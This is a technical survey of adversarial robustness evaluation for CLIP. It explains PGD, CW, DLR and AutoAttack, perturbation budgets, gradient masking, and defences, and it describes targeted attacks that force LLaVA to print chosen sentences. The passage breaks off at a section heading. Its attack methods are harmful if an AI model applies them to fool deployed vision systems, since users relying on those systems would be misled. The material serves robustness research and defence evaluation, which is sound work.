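# Threat models for testing the zero-shot adversarial robustness of CLIP

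## How CLIP classifies images and what zero-shot robustness measures

CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) is a neural network that OpenAI released in 2021 to match images with text. People use it to sort images into categories described in words, without training a new classifier for each task. Larger systems such as LLaVA, which answers questions about pictures, use CLIP's image encoder to process their visual input. Like other image classifiers, CLIP can misclassify an image when someone deliberately changes its pixels, even if the change is too small for a person to notice. Researchers have published many defences against such attacks since 2022. They usually report the share of images that the defended model still classifies correctly under attack, which depends on the attacker as much as on the defence. A threat model specifies the attacker's goal, the attacker's knowledge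 and the changes the attacker may make to the input.

### The classification rule

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained two networks together on 400 million pairs of images and captions. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and the text encoder turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. Training moved the embeddings of matching pairs closer together and those of mismatched pairs farther apart, so the embedding of a cat picture ends up close to those of sentences about cats.

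To classify an image, the user puts each candidate class into a template, usually "a photo of a [class]", and runs the resulting sentences through the text encoder. CLIP then computes the cosine similarity between the image and each sentence, that is, the cosine of the angle between the two embeddings. It is 1 when they point in the same direction and 0 when they stand at right angles. With φ for the image encoder, ψ for the text encoder and $t_k$ for the sentence about class $k$, the score and the probability of that class are

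$$s_k = \frac{\phi(x)\cdot\psi(t_k)}{\|\phi(x)\|\,\|\psi(t_k)\|}, \qquad p_k = \frac{\exp(s_k/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(s_j/\tau)}$$

and the prediction is the class with the highest score. The number τ is the temperature. CLIP's cosines tend to lie close together, and dividing them by a small τ spreads them out before the exponential turns them into probabilities. Radford and colleagues started τ at 0.07, let training adjust it, and capped the resulting multiplication at 100, which corresponds to τ = 0.01.

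This table shows how CLIP might classify a picture of a cat given three candidate classes, with τ = 0.01. The cosines are invented, but their size is realistic.

| Class | Cosine, original image | Probability | Cosine, attacked image | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 0.28 | 95.2% | 0.25 | 11.9% |
| dog | 0.25 | 4.7% | 0.27 | 88.0% |
| truck | 0.20 | 0.03% | 0.20 | 0.08% |

Changing two cosines by two or three hundredths is enough to turn a confident "cat" into a confident "dog". At τ = 1, the original image's probabilities would be 34.6%, 33.5% and 31.9%, and "cat" would still rank first because dividing the cosines by a positive number preserves their order. Some papers on CLIP's robustness therefore omit the temperature from the formula. This doesn't change the prediction, but it does change the loss that an attacker tries to increase.

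Once the user has chosen the sentences, their embeddings are fixed, and CLIP behaves like an ordinary classifier whose only input is the image. That classifier depends on the class list as well as the weights. Adding "lynx" to the three classes above changes the decision boundaries even though the network stays the same, so an altered picture can fool CLIP under one list but not another.

### Adversarial images, clean accuracy and robust accuracy

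Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Robust CLIP*, give the definition that most of this literature uses in some form. For an image $x$ with the true class $y$, an adversarial image $z$ is a valid image that satisfies

$$\arg\max_k \, s_k(z) \neq y \quad\text{and}\quad \|z-x\|_p \le \varepsilon$$

In words, CLIP misclassifies $z$, and $z$ lies within a distance ε of the original. The bound ε is called the perturbation budget. The distance is usually measured with the ℓ∞ norm, which is the largest change to any colour channel of any pixel. On the usual scale of 0 to 255, a budget of 1/255 lets the attacker move each value up or down by one step. An image of 224 by 224 pixels with three channels has 150,528 values, and the attacker may change all of them at once, each in the most damaging direction. Tests of CLIP mostly use budgets between 1/255 and 4/255.

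The budget sets the attacker's capabilities, which are one part of the threat model. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2019) lists two others, the attacker's goals and knowledge. An attack is untargeted if any wrong class will do, and targeted if the attacker needs a particular one. A white-box attacker can use the model's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker has only its outputs or no access at all. The common test of CLIP assumes an untargeted white-box attacker. *CLIP is Strong Enough to Fight Back* (Xing, Zhao and Sebe, 2025) describes this attacker as someone with full knowledge of CLIP's weights and gradients who searches for the change that most increases the classification loss for the true label. The search normally uses projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes a series of small steps that raise the loss while staying inside the budget.

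Two percentages summarise such a test. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly after the stated attack. For undefended CLIP, robust accuracy is much lower. *Adversarial Defense in Vision-Language Models* (Fu and Zhang, 2026) lists results for a ten-step PGD attack at 1/255 on the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP. Accuracy drops from 83.9% to 0.7% on Food101 (pictures of dishes), from 42.6% to zero on EuroSAT (satellite images), and from 85.7% to 14.7% on Caltech101 (everyday objects).

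Accuracy under attack and accuracy without an attack each mean little alone. On PCAM, a dataset of tissue scans with only two classes, one of the defended models that Schlarmann and colleagues tested scores about 50% both with and without an attack. A model that gave every scan the same answer would score equally well and be perfectly robust, but it would be useless.

### Why the measured figure is an upper bound

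A user of CLIP would like to know the share of images that the model classifies correctly under every permitted change. Nobody can compute this by trying all the changes. Even at 1/255, and counting only whole steps of the colour scale, a single image has up to 3^150,528 permitted variants, a number with more than 70,000 digits. So researchers run an attack, which searches for a change that makes the prediction wrong, and count the images for which it finds none.

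If the attack finds an adversarial image, anyone can confirm the failure by running the model on that image. If it finds nothing, an adversarial image may still exist that a better search would have found. Barring errors in the test, measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper bound on accuracy against the best attack in the same threat model.

Suppose a model classifies 70 of 100 images correctly. One attack makes it misclassify 30 of those, leaving 40. A second, weaker attack succeeds on 25 of the 70, including 10 that the first attack missed. Robust accuracy is then at most 30%, compared with 40% and 45% when each attack is used alone. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) recommends counting this way, choosing the best attack separately for each image.

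The bound can be quite loose in practice, judging by the record of ordinary image classifiers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) circumvented thirteen defences from leading machine-learning conferences, even though their inventors had already tried to attack them with full knowledge of how they worked. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as the standard test for its public ranking of defences, and cites a large study in which AutoAttack improved on almost all the original evaluations. Running an attack for more steps can also make it more successful. When Schlarmann and colleagues tried to force LLaVA to output sentences of their choosing, they succeeded far more often with 10,000 search steps than with 500.

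The bound also depends on the threat model. An upper bound measured at 1/255 remains valid at 4/255, because the larger budget includes all the smaller changes, but it may be far too high to be useful there.

### What "zero-shot" refers to

In image recognition research, "zero-shot" traditionally meant recognising categories that were absent from training. Radford and colleagues use the term more broadly, for performance on datasets whose training images the model was not trained on. CLIP was trained on 400 million captioned images from the internet, which probably included many cats and trucks, but not on the training split of the test dataset.

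The robustness test applies this idea to defences. Mao, Geng and colleagues introduced it in *Understanding Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness for Large-Scale Models* (2022) to test whether a defence learned on one set of images also protects CLIP on tasks outside that set. They adapted CLIP on a small set of training data with a loss called text-guided contrastive adversarial training (TeCoA), which pulls the embedding of an attacked image towards the text of its correct class. They compared retraining the encoder with visual prompt tuning, which leaves the weights alone and learns an addition to the visual input. Retraining worked better when text guided the training, while visual prompt tuning worked better without text. Across ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and 15 other datasets, robust accuracy rose by more than 31 points on average over undefended CLIP.

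Later work follows the same basic test. *Pre-trained Model Guided Fine-Tuning for Zero-Shot Adversarial Robustness* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) trains on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, and then runs white-box attacks on 15 other datasets. *Calibrating Uncertainty for Zero-Shot Adversarial CLIP* (2025) follows TeCoA's training protocol, including its light setting of two attack steps at 1/255. *Hierarchically Robust Zero shot* (2026) trains on ImageNet and tests on its validation images and 14 more datasets. The number and choice of test datasets vary between papers, so two published averages seldom cover the same images.

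Only the defender works zero-shot. The attacker computes a new attack for each test image, normally using the gradients of the model under test, the names of the test classes and the image's true label. Knowing the true label is a mild assumption, because someone altering a photograph of a cat can see that it shows a cat. It is a stronger assumption that the attacker knows the exact class names, because CLIP's users write their own class lists.

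*Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Language Models* (2024) distinguishes zero-shot robustness from in-distribution robustness, where training and test images come from the same dataset. Results from Schlarmann and colleagues show how much the two can differ. They trained ViT-L/14, a larger version of CLIP, on ImageNet with two defences, TeCoA and their own method FARE, which uses no labels. Both the training and the attack used a budget of 2/255. All figures are percentages.

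| Model | Clean, ImageNet | Clean, 13 other datasets | Robust, ImageNet | Robust, 13 other datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended CLIP | 74.9 | 73.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| TeCoA | 80.2 | 60.0 | 62.3 | 43.6 |
| FARE | 74.2 | 67.0 | 46.1 | 43.1 |

TeCoA leads by 16 points of robust accuracy on ImageNet, but by only half a point on the other datasets. Its clean accuracy is also 20 points lower on those datasets than on ImageNet, a slightly larger drop than in its robust accuracy. This suggests that much of the drop in robust accuracy comes from worse classification in general, not from weaker resistance to attack.

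Two of the thirteen other datasets, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, show ImageNet's own categories as artworks and drawings. TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet-R is 80.1%, compared with 87.9% for undefended CLIP. On a dataset of car models, it is 50.1%, compared with 77.9%.

### Three families of defence

Adversarial fine-tuning trains CLIP's image encoder further on attacked images and usually leaves the text encoder as it was. Each round has two halves: an attack looks for the change that most increases the loss, and training then adjusts the weights θ to reduce the loss on the attacked image:

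$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|z-x\|\le\varepsilon} L_\theta(z,y)\Big]$$

TeCoA uses the classification loss for $L$, which ties the encoder to the class names of the training set. Wang and colleagues found that the retrained weights drift far from the original ones. Their method, PMG-AFT, therefore adds one term that keeps the retrained model's output on an attacked image close to the original CLIP's output on the same image, and another that keeps the retrained model's outputs on clean and attacked images close to each other. They report gains of 4.99 points in robust accuracy and 8.72 points in clean accuracy over the best earlier method. FARE doesn't use class names. Its loss is the squared distance between the new embedding of the attacked image and the original CLIP's embedding of the clean one, $\|\phi(z)-\phi_{\text{orig}}(x)\|^2$. Schlarmann and colleagues prove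 that a small change in an image's embedding causes only a small change in its cosine similarity with any sentence's embedding, which helps explain why FARE keeps more of CLIP's performance on unfamiliar classes.

Adversarial prompt tuning leaves CLIP's weights frozen and learns part of the prompt, typically a handful of vectors that replace words in the template. Training adjusts these vectors so that the class sentences match attacked images better. According to *One Prompt Word is Enough to Boost Adversarial Robustness* (2024), a single learned word raised accuracy by 13% and robustness by 8.5% on average over hand-written prompts, at a budget of 4/255. *Revisiting the Robust Generalization of Adversarial Prompt Tuning* (2024) learns prompts for both encoders and adds a penalty when the predictions for the clean and attacked versions of an image disagree. These methods raise the question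 of whether the attacker has the learned prompt, which fine-tuning mostly avoids. At least one of them, AdvPT, assumes that the attacker has the model but not the prompt.

Test-time defences act while CLIP is in use, on each input, embedding or prompt. *TAPT* (2024) tunes prompts afresh for every test image, without labels. Test-time counterattacks (TTC), by Xing and colleagues, needs no training. It adds a little random noise to the image and measures how far the embedding moves. The embeddings of attacked images move unusually little, so when the movement falls below a threshold, TTC changes the pixels by up to 4/255 to push the embedding away from its original position; otherwise it adds only the noise. The part of a defence that makes such a decision is called its gate. For a test-time defence, every dataset is unseen, so ImageNet is just another test set. On the pet photographs of OxfordPets,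 Fu and Zhang list 38.4% robust accuracy for TeCoA, 57.9% for TTC and 77.2% for COLA, another training-free method, and they conclude that training-free defences show the stronger potential. They report the number of attack steps and the budget, but do not say whether the attacker computed the attack on the defended system (an adaptive attack) or on plain CLIP (a defence-unaware attack). The ranking may well depend on this, since adaptive attacks have circumvented test-time defences for other image classifiers, as Xing and colleagues acknowledge.

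## The attacker's loss and search method

A white-box attack on CLIP combines a loss with a search method. The loss is a number that rises as CLIP's answer for an image gets worse, and the search method changes the pixels to raise the loss. A tester who chooses either badly will miss adversarial images, and the defence will look stronger than it is.

### Projected gradient descent

Most tests of CLIP use PGD with the cross-entropy loss,

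$$L_{\text{CE}}(z,y) = -\log p_y(z)$$

This loss is close to zero when CLIP gives the true class $y$ a probability near 1, and it grows as that probability falls. The attacker starts near the original image $x$ and repeats one update:

$$z^{(i+1)} = \Pi\Big(z^{(i)} + \alpha\,\operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_z L(z^{(i)},y)\big)\Big)$$

1. Random start: the attacker adds noise to the image, within the budget ε. Different starts can lead to different results, so careful testers run the attack several times and count an image as misclassified if any run succeeds.
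2. Gradient: one pass forwards and one backwards through the image encoder give the slope of the loss for every colour value, that is, how fast the loss would rise if that value rose slightly.
3. Sign: the attacker keeps only the direction of each slope and discards its size.
4. Step: every value moves up or down by the step size α.
5. Projection (Π): any value that is now more than ε from its original goes back to the edge of the permitted range. Values that have left the colour scale go back to its end.
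6. Repetition: the attacker returns to the second item and continues for a fixed number of steps. "PGD-20" means 20 steps.

Suppose a colour value is 100, the budget is 4/255 and the step size is 1/255. If the random start moves the value to 103 and the gradient is positive three times in a row, the first step takes it to 104. Each of the next two steps would take it to 105, but the projection returns it to 104.

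Keeping only the sign of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ budget, which limits each value separately. For very small changes, the loss rises by roughly the sum of each value's slope times its change. That sum is largest when every value moves as far as the budget allows in the direction that raises the loss, however small its slope. Because these small effects add up, tiny budgets are enough to fool CLIP. If the true class leads its nearest rival by 0.05 in cosine similarity, the lead vanishes when each of the 150,528 values reduces it by about 0.0000003. The sum is accurate only close to the current image, so the attacker recomputes the gradient after every step.

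The step size and the number of steps have to fit the budget. At 4/255, each value can move within a range 8 levels wide on the 255-level colour scale. An attacker who moves a value by half a level per step needs 16 steps to cross that range, so a ten-step attack that starts at the wrong edge can't reach the other. With very large steps, the values jump back and forth past the best point.

Papers on fine-tuned encoders usually report separate step counts for the training and test attacks. The training attack is normally shorter because training needs a new attack for every image in every round. Dong, Koniusz and colleagues (2025), in *Robustifying Zero-Shot Vision Language Models by Subspaces Alignment*, trained with three steps and tested with 20. Their training attack starts from Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 and takes steps of 1/255, as large as its whole budget, so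 a value can cross the permitted range in two steps. They train on the images reached after each step as well as on the final ones, a change that alone raised average robust accuracy under AutoAttack from 39.29% to 40.73%. Schlarmann and colleagues used ten steps in training and 100 in the test.

### How the temperature changes the gradient

The temperature τ has no effect on CLIP's prediction, but it changes the direction in which a cross-entropy attack moves. The slope of the loss with respect to the cosine $s_k$ of class $k$ is

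$$\frac{\partial L_{\text{CE}}}{\partial s_k} = \frac{p_k - \mathbf{1}[k=y]}{\tau}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[k=y]$ is 1 for the true class and 0 for all others. The slope is negative for the true class, whose cosine the attacker wants to lower, and positive for the wrong classes. The following table works this out for an invented picture of a cat.

| Class | Cosine | Probability at τ = 0.01 | Slope at τ = 0.01 | Probability at τ = 1 | Slope at τ = 1 |
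|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| cat (true) | 0.30 | 0.993 | −0.674 | 0.350 | −0.650 |
| dog | 0.25 | 0.007 | +0.669 | 0.333 | +0.333 |
| truck | 0.20 | 0.00005 | +0.005 | 0.317 | +0.317 |

At τ = 0.01, the attack pushes up almost only "dog", the rival class that is easiest to reach, while at τ = 1 it pushes up "dog" and "truck" nearly equally.

Changing the temperature τ can reverse the direction in which PGD moves a pixel. Suppose that raising one colour value by a step changes the cosine of "cat" by +0.0001, that of "dog" by +0.0003 and that of "truck" by −0.0004. Raising it helps the attacker, because the cosine of "dog" gets closer to that of "cat". At τ = 0.01, the loss changes by about +0.00013 to first order, so PGD raises the value. At τ = 1, it changes by about −0.00009, because the fall in "truck" affects the loss almost as much as the rise in "dog", so PGD lowers the value.

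The problem grows with the number of classes. With ImageNet's 1,000 classes and cosines between 0.1 and 0.3, every probability at τ = 1 is close to 0.001. The nearest rival gets only about a thousandth of the upward pressure, so the attack mostly pushes the image away from its true class and towards the average of all the others. It may still succeed, but it uses the budget less directly. Schlarmann and colleagues write the cross-entropy loss using cosines without a temperature. A literal implementation of that formula, without CLIP's usual factor of 100, would run the attack at τ = 1.

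A very low temperature causes a different failure. When the true class has a large lead, a computer may round its probability to exactly 1, and the slope for the true class then becomes zero. With a single serious rival and τ = 0.01, this happens at a lead of about 0.17 in 32-bit numbers (single precision) and about 0.08 in 16-bit numbers (half precision). Numerical precision can therefore affect the strength of an attack. In their tests of LLaVA and OpenFlamingo, a similar system, Schlarmann and colleagues first ran a low-compute attack at half precision, then attacked the surviving images at single precision, which they describe as stronger but more computationally demanding.

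A defence can benefit from this rounding without being more robust. Dividing all the cosines by a smaller τ changes no predictions, so every adversarial image remains adversarial, but a cross-entropy attack may no longer find these images. This is a simple case of gradient masking, in which a defence gives the attacker useless gradients without removing the adversarial images.

### Losses that compare the leading classes

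The margin loss of Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner, usually shortened to CW, avoids probabilities. In its simplest form it subtracts the true class's cosine from that of the strongest wrong class:

$$L_{\text{CW}}(z,y) = \max_{k\neq y} s_k(z) - s_y(z)$$

For the cat picture, the loss is 0.25 − 0.30 = −0.05, and CLIP misclassifies the image when the loss is above zero. The slope is always −1 for the true class's cosine, +1 for the strongest rival's and zero for the rest, so it doesn't shrink when CLIP is confident. Multiplying all the cosines by 100 multiplies the loss and its gradient by 100, but PGD uses only the gradient's signs, so the attack stays the same.

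Carlini and Wagner originally used their loss to search for the smallest change that fools a classifier. In tests at a fixed budget, "CW" usually means PGD with the margin loss. At CLIP's temperature of 0.01, this attack takes steps much like those of a cross-entropy attack when one wrong class scores clearly above the others, as the nearly equal and opposite slopes of "cat" and "dog" in the table suggest. The two attacks differ more when several wrong classes have similarly high scores, which is common in datasets of car or aircraft models. Cross-entropy then pushes towards all of them, while the margin loss pushes only towards the highest-scoring one, which may change from step to step.

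Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein designed another loss for their 2020 attack suite AutoAttack. The difference of logits ratio (DLR) divides the margin by the distance between the highest and the third-highest score. A logit is a class score before its conversion into a probability, and for CLIP the cosine can take this role:

$$L_{\text{DLR}}(z,y) = -\,\frac{s_y - \max_{k\neq y} s_k}{s_{\pi_1} - s_{\pi_3}}$$

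Here $\pi_1$ is the class with the highest score, $\pi_2$ the class with the second-highest, and so on. For the cat picture the loss is −(0.30 − 0.25)/(0.30 − 0.20) = −0.5. With the temperature included, the scores are 30, 25 and 20, and the loss is still −0.5. An attacker who uses DLR can therefore include or omit the temperature, and a defender can't weaken the attack by rescaling the scores.

The division lets the attacker raise the loss without bringing the image closer to being misclassified. If the attacker lowers the cosine of "truck" from 0.20 to 0.10 and leaves the other two unchanged, the loss rises from −0.5 to −0.25, although the cosine of "dog" is no closer to that of "cat". The attacker can use up part of the search on such changes. DLR also needs at least three classes, so a tester can't use it on PCAM, which has only two, without changing the formula.

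### Untargeted and targeted attacks

The losses so far suit an untargeted attack. In a targeted attack, the attacker picks a wrong class $t$ and minimises $-\log p_t$, the cross-entropy for that class. The update is the same except that each step goes down the gradient instead of up.

Targeted losses are also useful for an untargeted goal. The attacker aims at one wrong class, then at another, and accepts any misclassification along the way. This helps when the strongest rival on the clean image is hard to reach but a lower-ranked class is easier. The targeted DLR loss works like this:

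$$L_{\text{DLR-T}}(z,y,t) = -\,\frac{s_y - s_t}{s_{\pi_1} - \tfrac{1}{2}\,(s_{\pi_3} + s_{\pi_4})}$$

The targeted loss needs four classes. If the cat picture had a fourth class with a cosine of 0.10, the loss for the target "truck" would be −0.10/0.15, or about −0.67. Raising this loss brings the cosine for "truck" closer to the one for "cat", even though "dog" started nearer.

The attacker's choice of loss is separate from the rule for counting successes, and the rule can have a larger effect on the result. Schlarmann and colleagues tested LLaVA with targeted and untargeted attacks, using the same fine-tuned encoder (FARE trained at 2/255) and the same test budget of 4/255. In the targeted test, they tried to make LLaVA print six chosen sentences, each on 25 images, and counted a success only if the output contained the exact sentence. With 10,000 search steps per image, they succeeded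 in 3 of 150 attempts, compared with all 150 against the undefended encoder. In the untargeted test, they only tried to make LLaVA's captions worse. The average CIDEr score, which measures how closely a caption matches captions written by people, fell from 109.9 to 31.0 on COCO, a collection of everyday photographs.

The defended system thus looks almost perfectly robust in the targeted test but loses more than two thirds of its caption quality in the untargeted one, even though the untargeted attacks used a much shorter search of 100 steps each. Making a system produce one exact sentence is far harder than making it produce any wrong one, so a low success rate for targeted attacks is weak evidence of accuracy under untargeted attacks.

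### Attacks that need no labels

An attacker can also leave out the text encoder and move the image's embedding as far as possible from where it started:

$$L_{\text{emb}}(z) = \|\phi(z) - \phi(x)\|_2^2$$

A common variant lowers the cosine between the two embeddings instead. Neither loss needs the true label or the class names, so the attack works even when the user's class list is secret. It can also damage any system that uses the same image encoder, including systems that do no classification.

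The random start is essential for this attack. At the original image, the distance is zero, its minimum, so the gradient is also zero and PGD started there would never move. A little noise shifts the embedding slightly, and the gradient then points in a direction that increases the distance.

The inequality that Schlarmann and colleagues prove about embeddings and cosines connects this loss with classification. If an embedding moves by a distance $d$, its cosine with any sentence changes by at most $2d/\|\phi(x)\|$. For "dog" to overtake "cat" from 0.05 behind, the changes in their two cosines must add up to at least 0.05, which requires

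$$d \;\ge\; \frac{0.05}{4}\,\|\phi(x)\| = 0.0125\,\|\phi(x)\|$$

To change a prediction that leads every other class by at least 0.05, the embedding has to move by at least 1.25% of its own length. If no permitted change moves it that far, the prediction is safe whatever the other class names are. A label-free attack can't establish this, because it reports only the largest movement its search found, and a larger one may exist.

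A large movement doesn't guarantee a misclassification either. If all three cosines fall by 0.10, to 0.20, 0.15 and 0.10, the embedding has moved a long way, but CLIP still classifies the image as "cat". The attack can also change the embedding's length, which increases the squared distance but doesn't affect any cosine. A label-free attack is therefore likely to leave more images correctly classified than an attack that uses the class names.

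FARE trains the encoder against an attack similar to this one, but its classification test uses labels and class names, so the attack's loss differs between training and testing. For TeCoA, the loss is cross-entropy with class names in both, although the names differ on test datasets other than ImageNet.

### APGD and AutoAttack

Ordinary PGD has a fixed step size that the tester must choose, and a size that works on one model may work badly on another. Auto-PGD (APGD), also by Croce and Hein, adjusts the step size during the search. It starts with steps of twice the budget, which can move a value from one edge of the permitted range to the other in a single step. At set checkpoints, if fewer than three quarters of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, APGD halves the step size and resumes from the best image found so far. Each update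 also adds part of the previous movement, which smooths the path. The tester chooses only the loss, the budget and the total number of steps.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in a fixed order:

- APGD with the cross-entropy loss
- APGD with the targeted DLR loss, normally aimed at nine wrong classes in turn
- FAB, which uses gradients to look for the smallest change that alters the prediction, and succeeds if that change fits the budget
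- Square Attack, which uses only the model's outputs

Each attack runs only on the images that the earlier ones failed to break, and the reported accuracy is the share of images that survive all four. Nine targets cover every wrong class in a ten-class dataset such as CIFAR-10, but only nine of the 999 wrong classes in ImageNet, normally the ones with the highest scores.

AutoAttack combines different attacks, which guards against several of the failures described above. If rounding spoils the cross-entropy gradient, the DLR loss may still work, and if the nearest rival class is hard to reach, one of the other eight targets may be easier. But AutoAttack takes more computing time. With the usual 100 steps, the two APGD attacks alone can need 1,000 gradients for an image that stays correctly classified, compared with 20 for one run of PGD-20.

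Testers therefore often run only part of the suite, and papers on CLIP sometimes use the name "AutoAttack" for APGD alone. Schlarmann and colleagues ran the first two attacks in their classification tests, with 100 steps each. They add that TeCoA's original evaluation used the untargeted DLR loss, which they call weaker. Dong and colleagues name AutoAttack in describing their tests but don't list its parts.

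Leaving out an attack can only raise the measured accuracy or leave it unchanged. For a fine-tuned encoder the difference is probably small, because the encoder is an ordinary network with usable gradients. It may be much larger for a test-time defence that interferes with gradients, since Square Attack is the only one of the suite's four attacks that works without them. Accuracy measured with only the two APGD attacks is still a valid upper bound on robust accuracy, but it isn't equivalent to a result from the full suite.

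### How fine-tuned encoders fare under stronger attacks

Dong and colleagues compared several fine-tuning methods under PGD-20, CW and AutoAttack. Their own method, Alignment of Subspaces (AoS), represents each image by a group of altered copies and each class by a group of reworded sentences. It trains the image encoder to match these groups instead of single embeddings. They trained every method on ImageNet and averaged the results over ImageNet and 14 other datasets. The next table gives average robust accuracy at 1/255, in percent, for two sizes of CLIP. The last column is the drop from PGD-20 to AutoAttack in percentage points.

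| Encoder | Method | PGD-20 | CW | AutoAttack | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | TeCoA | 38.91 | 37.85 | 37.62 | 1.29 |
| ViT-B | PMG-AFT | 39.72 | 38.70 | 38.09 | 1.63 |
| ViT-B | FARE | 37.93 | 37.56 | 37.18 | 0.75 |
| ViT-B | AoS | 43.88 | 42.94 | 42.18 | 1.70 |
| ViT-L | TeCoA | 42.86 | 39.08 | 38.43 | 4.43 |
| ViT-L | PMG-AFT | 43.64 | 39.56 | 38.91 | 4.73 |
| ViT-L | FARE | 43.18 | 40.23 | 39.62 | 3.56 |
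| ViT-L | AoS | 45.76 | 44.13 | 43.49 | 2.27 |

AutoAttack does not sharply reduce the robust accuracy of any of these encoders. On ViT-B, PGD-20 overstates robust accuracy by less than two points. On ResNet-50, an older type of network, accuracy dropped by 1.3 to 2.3 points.

A small drop is evidence against a bad step size or a vanishing cross-entropy gradient in PGD-20, because APGD and the DLR loss would probably have found many more adversarial images if either had made it fail. It is weaker evidence that no better attack exists. PGD, CW, APGD and FAB all follow gradients of the same network, so anything that makes one of them fail may make the others fail too. The CW and AutoAttack figures are also averages, which could hide a large drop on one dataset.

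On ViT-L the drop is larger, and most of it appears when the attack changes from PGD to CW. For TeCoA, this change accounts for 3.78 of the 4.43 points, which suggests that the choice of loss matters more here than AutoAttack's other features. However, Dong and colleagues give a step count for PGD but not for CW, and a longer CW search would produce the same pattern.

The stronger attacks also change the ranking. On ViT-L, PMG-AFT leads FARE by 0.46 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 0.71 under AutoAttack. AoS's lead over the next-best method grows from 2.12 to 3.87 points.

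AutoAttack can also shrink one defence's lead over another. When Dong and colleagues trained and tested at 3/255, PMG-AFT beat TeCoA by 2.97 points under PGD-20 (22.56% to 19.59%), but by only 0.18 points under the stronger AutoAttack (18.12% to 17.94%). A paper that reported only PGD-20 would have shown a clear improvement. Leads of two or three points over an earlier defence are common in this literature, so whether a new method counts as an advance can depend on which attack its inventors chose.

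A drop of a few points can also be a large share of a model's robust accuracy. Dong and colleagues repeated the comparison with visual prompt tuning, which on the smaller encoder trains about 92,000 parameters instead of 86 million. At 4/255, TeCoA's robust accuracy fell from 11.04% under PGD-20 to 7.19% under AutoAttack, and PMG-AFT's fell from 11.73% to 7.26%. These drops are about as large in points as those on ViT-L, but each is more than a third of the accuracy measured under PGD-20.

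PGD-20 takes less compute than AutoAttack and seems to be enough for comparing close variants of a single method. In their supplement, Dong and colleagues test nine versions of AoS that measure the distance between images and sentences in different ways. Switching from PGD-20 to AutoAttack lowers each version's score by 1.56 to 1.88 points without changing their ranking. Researchers can reasonably use PGD to choose between such versions during development and run AutoAttack on the final candidates. This shortcut is riskier for comparing different methods, as the result at 3/255 shows.

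The number of steps is a poor guide to an attack's strength when two papers differ in other settings. Fu and Zhang's ten-step PGD at 1/255 reduced undefended CLIP's accuracy to 0.7% on Food101 and 14.7% on Caltech101. Dong and colleagues report 6.94% and 22.04% for the same CLIP version and budget under 20-step PGD. The longer attack reduced accuracy less, so the extra steps can't explain the difference. Clean accuracy on Food101 is almost the same in both papers, 83.9% and 83.84%, which makes a large difference in that dataset's test images or class sentences less likely. The step size, random start and temperature remain possible causes, and repeating either test requires all three.

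## The size of the permitted change

Papers on CLIP report robust accuracy at budgets from 1/255 to 32/255, and a defence that does well at one end of this range may fail at the other. The attacker's freedom also depends on the norm, the image size and whether the attacker changes the image before or after CLIP's preprocessing.

### Two ways to measure a change

Suppose an image consists of $n$ colour values between 0 and 1, and let $\delta = z - x$ be the attacker's change. The two common norms are

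$$\|\delta\|_\infty = \max_i |\delta_i|, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{\sum_i \delta_i^2}$$

An ℓ∞ budget limits each value separately, while an ℓ2 budget limits the total, so a large change to one value leaves less for the rest. If every value moves by ε, the ℓ2 size of the change is $\varepsilon\sqrt{n}$, which grows with the image:

| Image size | Colour values | ℓ2 size at 1/255 | ℓ2 size at 4/255 | ℓ2 size at 8/255 |
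|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR) | 3,072 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 1.74 |
| 64 × 64 (TinyImageNet) | 12,288 | 0.43 | 1.74 | 3.48 |
| 224 × 224 (CLIP's usual input) | 150,528 | 1.52 | 6.09 | 12.17 |

*CLIPure* (Zhang, Bi and colleagues, 2025), a paper on a test-time defence, reports attacks on CIFAR-10 with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 and with an ℓ2 budget of 0.5. The ℓ∞ budget permits changes with an ℓ2 size of up to 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget, but it doesn't permit every change that the ℓ2 budget does. With the ℓ2 budget, an attacker can change a single value by 127 levels of the colour scale, or about 250 of the 3,072 values by eight levels each, whereas the ℓ∞ budget allows a change of up to eight levels in every value. Accuracy under one of these budgets therefore doesn't bound accuracy under the other.

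Two ordinary CIFAR-10 classifiers in the same paper show how much the norm can matter. Both were trained with the same adversarial method, one against ℓ∞ attacks and the other against ℓ2 attacks. The ℓ∞-trained classifier is more accurate under ℓ∞ attacks of size 8/255 (70.9% versus 53.3%) but less accurate under ℓ2 attacks of size 0.5 (69.7% versus 84.8%). Nearly all tests of CLIP use ℓ∞, so they give little information about attackers who concentrate their changes on a few pixels.

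The norm also determines how fast a prediction gives way as the budget grows. Let $m$ be the true class's lead over its strongest rival in cosine similarity. For small changes, the most that the attacker can take off this lead is about

$$\varepsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_1 \;\text{ under } \ell_\infty, \qquad \varepsilon\,\|\nabla m\|_2 \;\text{ under } \ell_2$$

where $\|\nabla m\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute slopes for all colour values. In both cases, doubling the budget roughly doubles the loss. If an image has a lead of 0.05 and loses 0.02 for each 1/255, CLIP still classifies it correctly at 2/255 but not at 4/255. Robust accuracy at a given budget is thus roughly the share of images whose lead is large enough, relative to their slopes, to survive it.

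### Where the usual budgets come from

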